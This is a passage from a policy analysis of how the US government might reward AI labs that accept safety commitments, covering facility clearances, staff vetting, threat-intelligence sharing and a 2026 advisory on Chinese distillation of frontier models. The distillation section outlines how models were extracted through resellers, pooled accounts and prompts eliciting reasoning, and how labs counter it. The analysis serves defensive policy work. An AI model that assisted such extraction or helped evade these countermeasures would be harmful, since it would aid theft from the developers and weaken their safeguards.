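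An investor's voting rights and vetoes would matter most to DCSA, but funding announcements usually give the amount raised and leave these out. The Gulf funds aren't publicly known to have board seats at these labs. On that evidence, they look more like the passive investor in the example, and a board resolution might be enough to address their stakes.

Outsiders can't easily tell which labs are already cleared, because a company isn't allowed to use its facility clearance for advertising. It can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job listings are a better clue than press releases. Google is known to handle classified data. OpenAI said in February 2026 that cleared engineers would support its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Employees can't see classified information until their company has qualified, so OpenAI presumably had a facility clearance or expected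 one soon.

Anthropic's models have run on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic has its own clearance, since a cleared partner can run the software. SpaceX almost certainly has a clearance, because it launches satellites for American intelligence agencies. However, DCSA processes parent companies and subsidiaries separately, so SpaceX's clearance wouldn't automatically cover a subsidiary that develops AI.

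### Ways to avoid a full facility clearance

An agency with an urgent warning doesn't have to wait eight months. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances to brief them on attacks against their websites. The executives joined a classified video conference from FBI field offices around the country. An agency could arrange a similar briefing for a lab's head of security next week if it wanted to. In an emergency that involves an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland, President Obama's 2009 order on classification also lets an agency head share classified information with people who have no clearance. The theft of a powerful model might qualify, but the routine theft of trade secrets probably wouldn't.

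One-off briefings are best for a single important decision, such as whether to move a model off a compromised network. They are a poor way to deliver ongoing warnings.

The Department of Homeland Security has a more lasting arrangement for companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the rule, copied in CustomsMobile's *§ 117.22*, the department can decide who in those companies gets a clearance and share classified cybersecurity information with them. It also does much of the work that a company's own security officer would normally do. A company doesn't have to sell anything to the military to take part, so this arrangement better suits a lab that just wants to protect itself.

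A lab would have to count as critical infrastructure. According to the eCFR, the term covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health, such as banks and power plants. The government's list of critical sectors includes information technology but has no separate sector for AI labs. A lab whose models run inside thousands of companies has a decent argument that it qualifies. Homeland Security would decide, and it could brief a lab that the NSA had turned away.

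A lab can also seek a limited facility clearance, which covers a single contract, agreement or circumstance. The sponsoring agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk, and the lab gets access only to that agency's information. The lab must still meet the other requirements, so a limited clearance saves less work than one might expect. It might suit an NSA partnership that covers only threats to model weights.

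### Who gets in

The government designed these rules to keep secrets safe with contractors, and they are a reasonable test of whether a company can be trusted with classified documents. They don't cover whether a company tests its models before release or lets auditors in. The requirement of honest business conduct comes closest, but a lab can meet it even if it rejects every proposed safety commitment.

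The four companies below are invented.

| Company | Accepts the shared commitments? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Small American lab with no government work | Yes | No clearance unless an agency offers to sponsor it |
| American subsidiary of a French lab | Yes | Needs a sponsor and a special security or proxy agreement |
| Large American lab with a classified contract and passive foreign investors | No | Can qualify with a board resolution |
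| Defense contractor that has begun training advanced models | No | Probably cleared already |

The two companies that accept the commitments have the most trouble qualifying, while the two that refuse them can qualify fairly easily. Real labs wouldn't divide so neatly, but the clearance rules wouldn't prevent it.

An agency running a reward scheme could partly fix this by promising to sponsor every lab that signs. That would greatly help a small lab that might otherwise never find a sponsor, but it would do almost nothing for Google. The agency could also reserve some briefings for labs that sign, because a clearance makes a company eligible to receive secrets but doesn't entitle it to any. Cleared companies that hadn't signed would then need another agency to brief them.

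Foreign-owned labs are harder to accommodate. A foreign parent can create an American subsidiary for government work, as Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* describes. But if the weights and most of the security staff are in Paris, cleared employees in Virginia can't do much with a warning they aren't allowed to share with the Paris staff.

### Labs outside the United States

A foreign lab will usually do better to ask its own government for help. A British lab can get advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority without an American clearance. For regular access to British secrets, it would need a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor, as in the United States. Canada changed its law in 2024 to let its domestic intelligence service share more information with companies and other organizations outside the federal government.

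American intelligence can reach these labs indirectly. If the NSA learns of a plot against a lab in London, it can tell GCHQ, which would normally need American permission before passing the warning on. Britain and Canada exchange a great deal of intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. France isn't a member, so a French lab such as Mistral would probably receive less American intelligence, or receive it later. French agencies do have their own sources, however.

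Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner, so it can seek British advice locally while Google's cleared staff deal with the US government. But Google's security team in California can't share classified American information with a colleague in London without the US government's approval.

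## How staff are vetted

A facility clearance covers a company and its key managers. Most engineers who handle a lab's models never go through that process, so the lab has to vet them another way. It can run its own checks, but a government has records that private investigators can't search.

### Fake applicants and recruited employees

Gekker and colleagues recount how North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice may keep dozens of such laptops running in a "laptop farm". The operative logs in from abroad but appears to be in the United States. An ordinary background check can miss this because the stolen identity belongs to a real person, often with a clean record. An agency that has investigated earlier cases may recognize the mailing address.

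Screening applicants doesn't catch employees who turn to theft later. The best-documented case at an AI company is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, and prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. According to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He also founded an AI company, Zhisuan, and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government. He resigned in December 2023.

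In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions, which carried up to ten years each, stood. Ding got a day less than one year in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities linked to him.

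A chip industry case also ended in a light sentence. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and received a sentence of time served, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Such sentences probably won't deter many people who expect to get rich from what they steal, so labs have more reason to rely on prevention.

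Government vetting probably would not have stopped Ding. A check in 2019 would have come three years before he began the uploads. A repeat check in late 2023 might have found Zhisuan, but a private firm that searches Chinese company records could have found it too, and Google's own systems could have flagged the uploads. The government might have helped most by providing travel records. According to Ding's 2024 indictment, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

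Experts still consider people a weak point. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how attackers might obtain a lab's research ideas for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and the specialists rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some of the danger comes from loyal employees who say too much at a conference, and no background check would identify them.

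### Three kinds of check

Ordinary commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, but they can't show whether someone has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. For a security clearance, government investigators look much further into a person's life, and the person may face prosecution for lying to them.

Government-assisted vetting falls between the two. NSPM-11 mentions "assisting with personnel vetting" without defining it. Gekker and colleagues describe one version, in which the government runs selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. According to RAND, government agencies already vet people for their own "public trust" positions, which involve no access to classified information.

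| | Commercial check | Government-assisted vetting | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A private firm | The lab, while an agency searches its own records | Government investigators |
| Typical sources | Court records, past employers | Also intelligence and border records | Also interviews, finances and a long questionnaire |
| Who decides | The lab | The lab, on the government's advice | The government |
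| Open to noncitizens | Yes | Yes, if the agency agrees | Not ordinarily |
| Allows access to secrets | No | No | Yes, with a need to know |

Officials use Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in force since 2017, to decide who gets a clearance. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

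Foreign influence means someone abroad could pressure the person, for example through a parent in Shanghai. Foreign preference means the person has acted as if they favor another country. A foreign relative or an old debt doesn't automatically disqualify someone. Officials weigh how serious and recent a problem is, whether the person disclosed it, and what has changed since. If they still have doubts, they must decide in favor of national security.

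A lab doesn't need all 13 guidelines. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, suggests adapting factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability for a lab's most sensitive jobs. A lab might reasonably ignore an engineer's drug use in college but worry about an undisclosed consulting contract in Beijing.

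### Stricter checks for more sensitive jobs

Just Security proposes vetting employees according to the harm they could do. For most staff, a lab would confirm their legal status and compare their names with government lists of restricted people and organizations. It would also review the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. The idea comes from American arms-export rules, under which a company screens foreign employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few people who could move model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

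The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from labs, government specialists and data center companies, proposes stricter vetting. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. Staff at the third level must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and investigators interview them and their references. Those at the fifth, who look after the model weights, also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving and work in the most secure areas only in pairs. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

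The SL5 standard would require ordinary staff, such as salespeople, to complete a long questionnaire, but Just Security's scheme would not. The lighter approach seems better for staff who can't access an unreleased model, partly because the completed forms would be worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A lab's file of its engineers' debts and foreign relatives would be similarly useful to a foreign recruiter.

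Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff adopts Just Security's three tiers and repeats the checks at intervals based on the SL5 standard. The numbers of people, the hours per check and the 15-month interval are invented.

| Tier | People | Check | Hours per check | Repeated every | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to unreleased models | 2,100 | Legal status and restricted lists | 0.5 | 18 months | 700 |
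| Use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests | 840 | Also foreign travel, contacts and finances | 8 | 15 months | 5,400 |
| Can move weights or disable safeguards | 60 | Also a detailed questionnaire, interviews and continuous vetting | 60 | 13 months | 3,300 |

The total is about 9,400 hours a year, or the work of five or six full-time investigators. Giving everyone the strictest check would take nearly 100 investigators. The middle tier could easily grow, because labs like their staff to try new models early. If all 3,000 people could use unreleased models, the lab would need about 13 investigators, so limiting access reduces vetting costs as well as the risk of theft.

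The lab could do most of this work without a government agency's help. It might ask the government to search its records only for the 900 people in the upper two tiers, or only for the 60 in the top one. Six labs of this size would submit at most 5,400 names, which is very few for a government that vets millions of people.

Even so, the private version may not be good enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance program, but they list its adequacy as an open question. A June 2026 revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers labs a choice between a formal government partnership and the private system. It rates the partnership as stronger and expects even the private system to benefit greatly from government information. Government help with vetting is therefore a plausible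 reward for signing an agreement.

Government files have gaps. An agency may know a lot about an engineer who grew up in Ohio and very little about one who arrived from Chengdu at 24. If a search finds nothing, the person may be trustworthy, or nobody may have collected anything on them, so the agency should tell the lab how much it was able to check.

### Why citizens-only rules would hurt labs

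Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a CSET figure that Just Security cites. Just Security also cites a talent tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank, which covers researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences. In that group, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years before. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent now work for American institutions.

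These figures don't measure the share of noncitizens at any lab. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens, some foreign-educated ones are Americans who studied abroad, and labs don't publish their own numbers. But if 25 of the 60 people in the invented lab's top tier were noncitizens, requiring clearances would remove 25 of the people who know its most sensitive systems best. Most permanent residents must wait five years to apply for citizenship, and someone on a work visa must first become a permanent resident. Many of the 25 would probably leave, perhaps for a foreign lab.

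A lab usually can't impose such a rule on its own either. American law generally bars employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents and refugees unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

British practice is more flexible. For the mid-level clearance, called Security Check, officials normally look for about five years' residence in the UK, although some posts are open only to British citizens. A foreign researcher at a London lab may therefore qualify for a clearance that they could not get in San Francisco.

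The Information reported that some American officials had floated going much further than a citizenship rule for clearances, by barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2026 executive order, but an export-control letter that month briefly forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff from two models.

Just Security argues instead for a technology control plan, a company's written procedure for deciding who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). In a plan, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel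 screening, training and self-evaluation.

AI labs would have to adapt the usual record-keeping. A chipmaker can log who opened a controlled file, but an AI model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored. Just Security therefore proposes that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

Under such a plan, a Chinese researcher could use an unreleased model to improve training code but would stay off the team that tests whether the model can help design a weapon. If a job involved controlled technology, the lab would need a license for that person, and each application covers only one employee. The government can waive this requirement for some nationals of partner countries, but has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. For military technology, its policy is to deny them licenses. Most foreign staff could keep working under the plan, but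 some cases would still be slow and awkward for labs.

### California's disclosure rule

Most leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a job candidate's character or reputation must tell the candidate in writing about the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission. The candidate can also ask for a copy of the report.

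That is a sensible protection against false gossip, but it causes trouble when the candidate might be a spy. If the report identifies a suspicious contact in Shenzhen, the candidate can warn that person. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, complained that the law can stop companies from checking candidates for foreign influence.

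ICRAA is most restrictive when a lab hires specialist firms for routine screening. It waives the requirements for advance notice and permission when an employer orders a report because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. It also applies mainly to outside investigators, so a lab's own staff can do some of the work.

Just Security's remedy is for a government agency to search its own records, keep the findings and send the lab only a recommendation on access, so that the lab has no report to hand over. ICRAA's definition of a reporting agency covers people who collect information for a fee, so a free federal check would probably fall outside it, although a court might have to decide. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state's disclosure rules for specified sensitive AI jobs while keeping the state's other protections. Nevo likewise expects that screening AI staff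 may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Suppose that two of the 900 people in the invented lab's upper tiers work for a foreign intelligence service. The government's search identifies one of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The lab then receives 19 negative recommendations, of which 18 concern innocent people. It can't tell which one is right, because the agency has withheld the evidence.

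The lab will be tempted to follow every recommendation, since a manager who ignores one and then loses the model weights will struggle to justify that decision. The agency could reduce the harm from this deference by saying how confident it is and giving a broad reason. If the reason is "We doubt this person's identity", the lab can check it openly with the employee without exposing the agency's source.

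Investigators can also misunderstand the technology. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending the design of a restricted device to China. They dropped the case after experts explained that he had sent plans for something else. Xi could fight the accusation because he knew what it was, whereas an engineer who fails a secret check might never learn of the accusation against them.

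Discrimination would be just as hard to detect. Executive Order 12968 bars officials from discriminating by national origin when they decide who may see secrets, as a nominee acknowledged in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025). But a recommendation about a private job isn't a decision on access to secrets, so an agency offering this help should promise in writing to follow the same rule. It could also publish how often it recommends against people of each nationality, for all labs combined. A high rate for one country would give an inspector general a reason to examine the files, though it wouldn't prove bias, since some countries spy more than others.

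The lab also faces legal risk, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids private employers to discriminate by national origin. The Act has an exception for jobs on which a law or executive order imposes a national security requirement, but NSPM-11 offers voluntary help and imposes no requirement on labs. A lab that moved only its Chinese-born engineers off sensitive work would have a weak defense if it said the government had advised it to.

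Contractors' employees have more protection when they apply for a clearance. If the government intends to refuse, it sends them written reasons, and they can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Just Security's article doesn't describe any appeal against a negative recommendation. A lab could let employees ask for a review, but its managers wouldn't know the reasons for the recommendation either.

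Nuclear power plants have a better arrangement. Their operators, mostly private companies, must investigate anyone who will enter sensitive areas unescorted and check their fingerprints against FBI records. Foreign nationals can qualify. Anyone the operators reject has the right to know why, provide more information and have an impartial manager review the decision.

This works because most of the evidence, such as a criminal record or a failed drug test, isn't secret. For cases that rest on intelligence, labs and agencies could borrow from immigration law in Britain and Canada, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can see secret evidence and challenge it on a person's behalf. The advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with that person, who may be the only one able to explain an innocent meeting in Shanghai. This is a serious handicap, but an advocate could at least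 ask whether the agency had confused an engineer with someone of the same name.

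## How far the help can be kept from outsiders

The NSA can refuse to brief a lab, but it can't stop the lab from reading the same warning once the government publishes it, or from hearing it from another company. In the earlier formula for whether a lab signs, *f* is the fraction of the help's value that an outsider gets anyway. For general threat intelligence, *f* tends to rise over time.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

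On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory warning about Chinese distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They marked the document TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may pass it on.

The agencies listed which American models each company had copied and often which skills it was after. Moonshot, for example, had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also described how the companies got access. Gray-market resellers called "transfer stations" hid where requests came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and if a lab blocked one route, software switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to write out its reasoning. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation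 of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this teaches the copying model a method as well as an answer.

The agencies recommended that labs look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their usage limit, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. They also recommended that labs compare findings with other labs, cloud providers and resellers, though SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't say who would organize this.

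Publishing the advisory weakens the second countermeasure. The agencies wrote that the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect defenses, and any distiller who reads the advisory will know what to check for. The same advice would probably have worked better in a private briefing, at least for a while.

A briefed lab can also ask questions. The agencies said DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. A lab with a contact at the NSA could find out which detail is wrong.

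### What labs knew beforehand

The leading labs already knew much of what was in the advisory. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published 197 days earlier on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described the resale networks and the prompts that drew out Claude's reasoning, and reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

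In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic had therefore identified four of the six companies before the agencies published. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a House committee in February, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

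The most useful new information for these two labs was probably which of their rivals' models the Chinese companies had copied, and by what routes. An outsider that had read Anthropic's post already knew the main methods.

Labs with security clearances may have learned more before September, but this is an inference that no public source confirms. In April the White House promised to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors behind distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. That same week OpenAI and Anthropic gave House staff separate classified briefings that touched on the subject, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Both labs presumably had people who could discuss it with the agencies at a classified level. But the labs were giving information in these briefings, not receiving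 it, and SecureWorld writes that the agencies drew on industry disclosures for the advisory. Some of the intelligence that a cleared lab received may therefore have come from another lab.

### Why agencies publish

Distillation directly harms few companies, but its traffic passes through many others. A briefing for five labs wouldn't reach the cloud providers and resellers that carry it, some of which are foreign or have no cleared staff. A public document can reach all of them. WaterISAC (2026), which passes security warnings to water utilities, circulated the advisory two days after it came out. Water utilities don't train advanced models, so this mainly shows how freely a public warning spreads, not who needed it.

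CISA and its partners had reason to make their August 2025 warning about Chinese state hacking public. They called the hacking a global threat and urged "all organizations" to look for signs of it. The more targets an attacker has, the harder it is to justify a private warning. A plot to steal one lab's weights has few possible victims, so intelligence about it could stay exclusive for much longer than intelligence about distillation.

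Naming the companies publicly may also deter them. A secret accusation can't damage a company's reputation with foreign customers or prepare the public for sanctions. Just Security describes a bill that would create a public list of companies that extract American models and let the President impose sanctions on them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says that advisories this detailed tend to appear shortly before officials discuss sanctions.

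There is little sign yet that public accusations deter distillation. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it continued for six weeks after the White House condemned industrial-scale distillation. However, the State Department's warning in April concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Alibaba may react differently now that it has been accused too.

Diplomats need material they can share with foreign governments. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department told its staff in April to raise the issue with those governments. An ally that wants to shut down a reseller on its territory will find a public advisory easier to use than a secret report. Publication also forces the agencies to be careful about what they claim. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The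 Next Web points out that this wording does not accuse Beijing of directing them.

Some public warnings contain little that a lab would have benefited from hearing early. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI models with advanced hacking abilities were months away. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* found that the warning cited no secret sources and that its reasoning largely matched what outside experts had been saying for months.

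Agencies also publish practical advice. In October, CISA and the NSA led the writing of guidance on sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which labs test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on that subject. A bill in Congress would also produce federal advice on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

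### A private warning that became public after 36 days

Agencies seldom reveal when they first warned companies privately, but the dates of both the private and public warnings are known for a Chinese hacking campaign against American gas pipelines. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Department of Homeland Security began sending confidential alerts to pipeline companies on 29 March 2012. The department published a less detailed account on 4 May, 36 days later.

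The government withheld the attackers' identity for much longer. CISA and the FBI did not publicly attribute the campaign to Chinese state hackers until July 2021. If any of the companies learned in 2012 who was responsible, it knew nine years before the public. But an engineer rarely needs to know which government employs an intruder to block them, so the attackers' identity may not have been the most useful information the government held.

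Early notice didn't always lead to early protection either. According to the Monitor, the department asked companies to leave the intruders alone for a time if operations didn't seem to be in danger, presumably so investigators could watch them. A lab promised 60 days' notice should ask whether it may act on the warning during those 60 days.

The 2012 case shows that publication can come within weeks, and that different parts of the same warning can stay private for very different lengths of time. One case can't establish a typical interval.

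### Other ways the information spreads

A lab excluded from the government's help can buy some of what it misses from private security firms. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security firm, found that hackers linked to China made 38 percent more targeted intrusions in 2025. Such a figure could help an executive argue for a bigger security budget, but it doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service has orders to steal from that particular lab.

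Labs also share security information with one another. Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that labs were still sharing only limited information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum in April because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. The Just Security author's organization has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. Clearer rules would improve security, but they would also make government briefings less valuable as a reward, since labs could get more of the same information from one another.

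In 2025 the Forum's members included Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which was among the six companies at the White House for the September 2026 safety accord. If the government briefed only the accord's signers, Google could still pass some of what it found to Amazon.

An agency can limit who sees a warning to some extent, even when the warning is unclassified. The label TLP:RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it, and TLP:AMBER lets them share it with others in their organization and its clients who need it. These labels depend on agreement and trust rather than law. They also don't cover everything a lab learns by acting on a warning. If Google searches its logs after a warning and finds 300 fraudulent accounts, the account records are its own data.

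The planned AI information-sharing center could widen or narrow access to threat intelligence, depending on who can join. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security set one up so that leading labs and national security agencies can exchange this intelligence. If any lab could join, labs without safety commitments would get the same bulletins as those with them. Restricting membership to labs with safety commitments would make the center a convenient way to reward them.

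A broader proposal would make it harder to exclude outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report recommending that the government recognize AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of helping to protect it. The designation would open a range of federal services to the industry, presumably including companies that had not signed any agreement.

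Cloud providers can protect an outsider without telling it anything. If the NSA warns a cloud company about a flaw in its servers, the company will fix the servers for all its customers. Cloud companies also see attacks on several labs. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Business ties can also make it awkward to exclude a lab. Anthropic rents servers from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so a warning about those servers would have to go to a competitor's parent company.

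Staff who learn how foreign hackers operate keep that knowledge when they change employers. Their nondisclosure agreements still apply, but an engineer who knows of a secret flaw in a brand of network switch may choose a different brand for a new employer without saying why. This kind of leak is slow, and an agency would struggle to prevent it without restricting where people can work.

### What 60 days' notice is worth

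This example and its figures are invented. A Chinese company is distilling the models of two American labs, taking 500,000 exchanges a day from each. (Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba campaign average about 640,000 a day.) The NSA briefs a member 60 days before it publishes an advisory. Each lab needs a week to find and block the accounts.

| Day | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Receives a private warning | Knows nothing |
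| −53 | Blocks the accounts after losing 3.5 million exchanges | Still losing 500,000 exchanges a day |
| −30 | Government hackers test whether a fake customer can still get in | Gets no test |
| 0 | Reads the advisory and learns little | Learns of the campaign |
| +7 | Gets a specific warning that the distiller has opened new accounts | Blocks the old accounts after losing 33.5 million exchanges |
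| +30 | Has fixed the weaknesses that the test found | Still doesn't know about its own weaknesses |

The member's early notice saves it 30 million exchanges. Whether that is a large share of the warning's value depends on how long the campaign would have lasted. Let *T* be the number of days it would have continued after the private warning if nobody had stopped it, *l* the lead time, and *d* the days a lab needs to respond. If the outsider still has time to benefit from the advisory, the exclusive share is

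1 − *f* = *l* / (*T* − *d*)

If the campaign would have lasted a year, the exclusive share of the warning's value is 60 / 358, or about 17 percent, and the outsider gets the other 83 percent by waiting for the advisory. But if the campaign would have ended by itself on day 0, the advisory would come too late to help the outsider, and all of the warning's value would be exclusive. The Alibaba campaign lasted only 45 days.

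Lead time therefore matters most against fast attackers. It is especially important for protecting model weights, because a thief who copies them on day −20 still has them after the lab reads the warning on day 0.

The calculation probably understates the member's advantage in one respect, because distillers can read the advisory too and may change their accounts before the outsider finds them. It also leaves out the possibility that distillers the member blocks will send their traffic to the outsider's model instead, in which case the member's gain would come partly at the outsider's expense.

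An agency could make the reward more valuable by delaying publication, but each extra day would leave every uninformed company exposed. Before an advisory comes out, three agencies have to agree on the wording and remove anything that could expose a source, which probably takes weeks. Briefing members during that time would be a better way to give them a head start, because it wouldn't delay the advisory for anyone else.

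### Help that publication can't replace

Tailored help keeps its value because it concerns one lab. No agency would publish a warning that an intruder has taken over a particular engineer's account, and other labs would have little use for it. Officials might not stay silent while an outside lab was being robbed, but if they did, that lab couldn't find the warning elsewhere.

Outsiders would also find it hard to replace state vetting. An agency that recognizes a job applicant's false identity can choose to tell only the lab that asked. The applicant may then apply to an outsider, which would have to rely on its own checks.

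Hands-on technical help can only partly be kept from outsiders. An NSA official described to The Washington Times a case in which the agency knew that hackers were targeting a particular product. The agency bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while it worked with four companies to reduce the threat. Those companies got help that a bulletin could not have given them. But if the manufacturer then fixed the flaw in a software update, every owner of the device would eventually benefit.

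A test of one lab's defenses is less useful to anyone else. The government's hackers might discover that a night-shift technician can open the server room alone, or that an old test account still has access to the model weights. Another lab can't find the flaws in its own doors and accounts by reading about these. It would need its own test, and the government can decide whether to provide one.

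## Whether a government can refuse to help a lab that stays out

The NSA can decide not to test the defenses of a lab that stays out, but the lab may doubt that the agency would stick to that decision. Stolen weights endanger the whole country whether or not the lab signed an agreement, so officials who learn that a theft is likely will want to prevent it.

In the earlier formula for whether a lab signs, *p* is the lab's estimate of the chance that the government would actually refuse to help a lab that stays out. If *p* is near zero, the help gives a lab almost no reason to sign, even if the lab values it highly and couldn't get it anywhere else.

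### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan analyzed this kind of problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the Independent Review republished in 2025. A Samaritan who can't bear to watch someone suffer will help even a person who could have avoided the trouble. As a result, according to the economics website Econlib, people who expect a bailout are likely to take fewer precautions.

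Suppose a lab dislikes the commitments but would accept them if that were the only way to get the help. The lab and the government then rank the possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Government's ranking | Lab's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The lab signs and gets help | Best | Second |
| The lab stays out and gets help anyway | Second | Best |
| The lab stays out and gets no help | Worst | Worst |

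Once the lab has stayed out, the government would rather help it than refuse. The lab can predict this, so it stays out. It would sign if it believed the government would refuse.

According to ProMarket, an online economics publication, Buchanan's essay was partly about "strategic courage". For a government, that would mean refusing to help one lab now and accepting the danger so that other labs take the next refusal seriously.

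*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* disputes that the Samaritan faces a dilemma. It shows that if the Samaritan cares enough about the other person, they end up in a situation that neither could improve without making the other worse off. That may well describe a government and a single outsider, but it leaves out the labs that signed. They would be keeping their commitments while a competitor got the same help without making any, and they might decide to stop keeping them.

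Thomas Schelling, another American economist, had already studied how to make threats believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it, others will expect that person to back down. Schelling's answer was to give up the freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. A security agency has few ways to do this, because the White House can easily reverse its refusal to help a lab.

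### When a refusal is believable

Let *H* be the harm to the country from a theft, and *G* what the government gains in a year by keeping its word. As before, *q* and *r* are the yearly chances of theft without and with government help. A refusal is believable only if

*G* > (*q* − *r*)*H*

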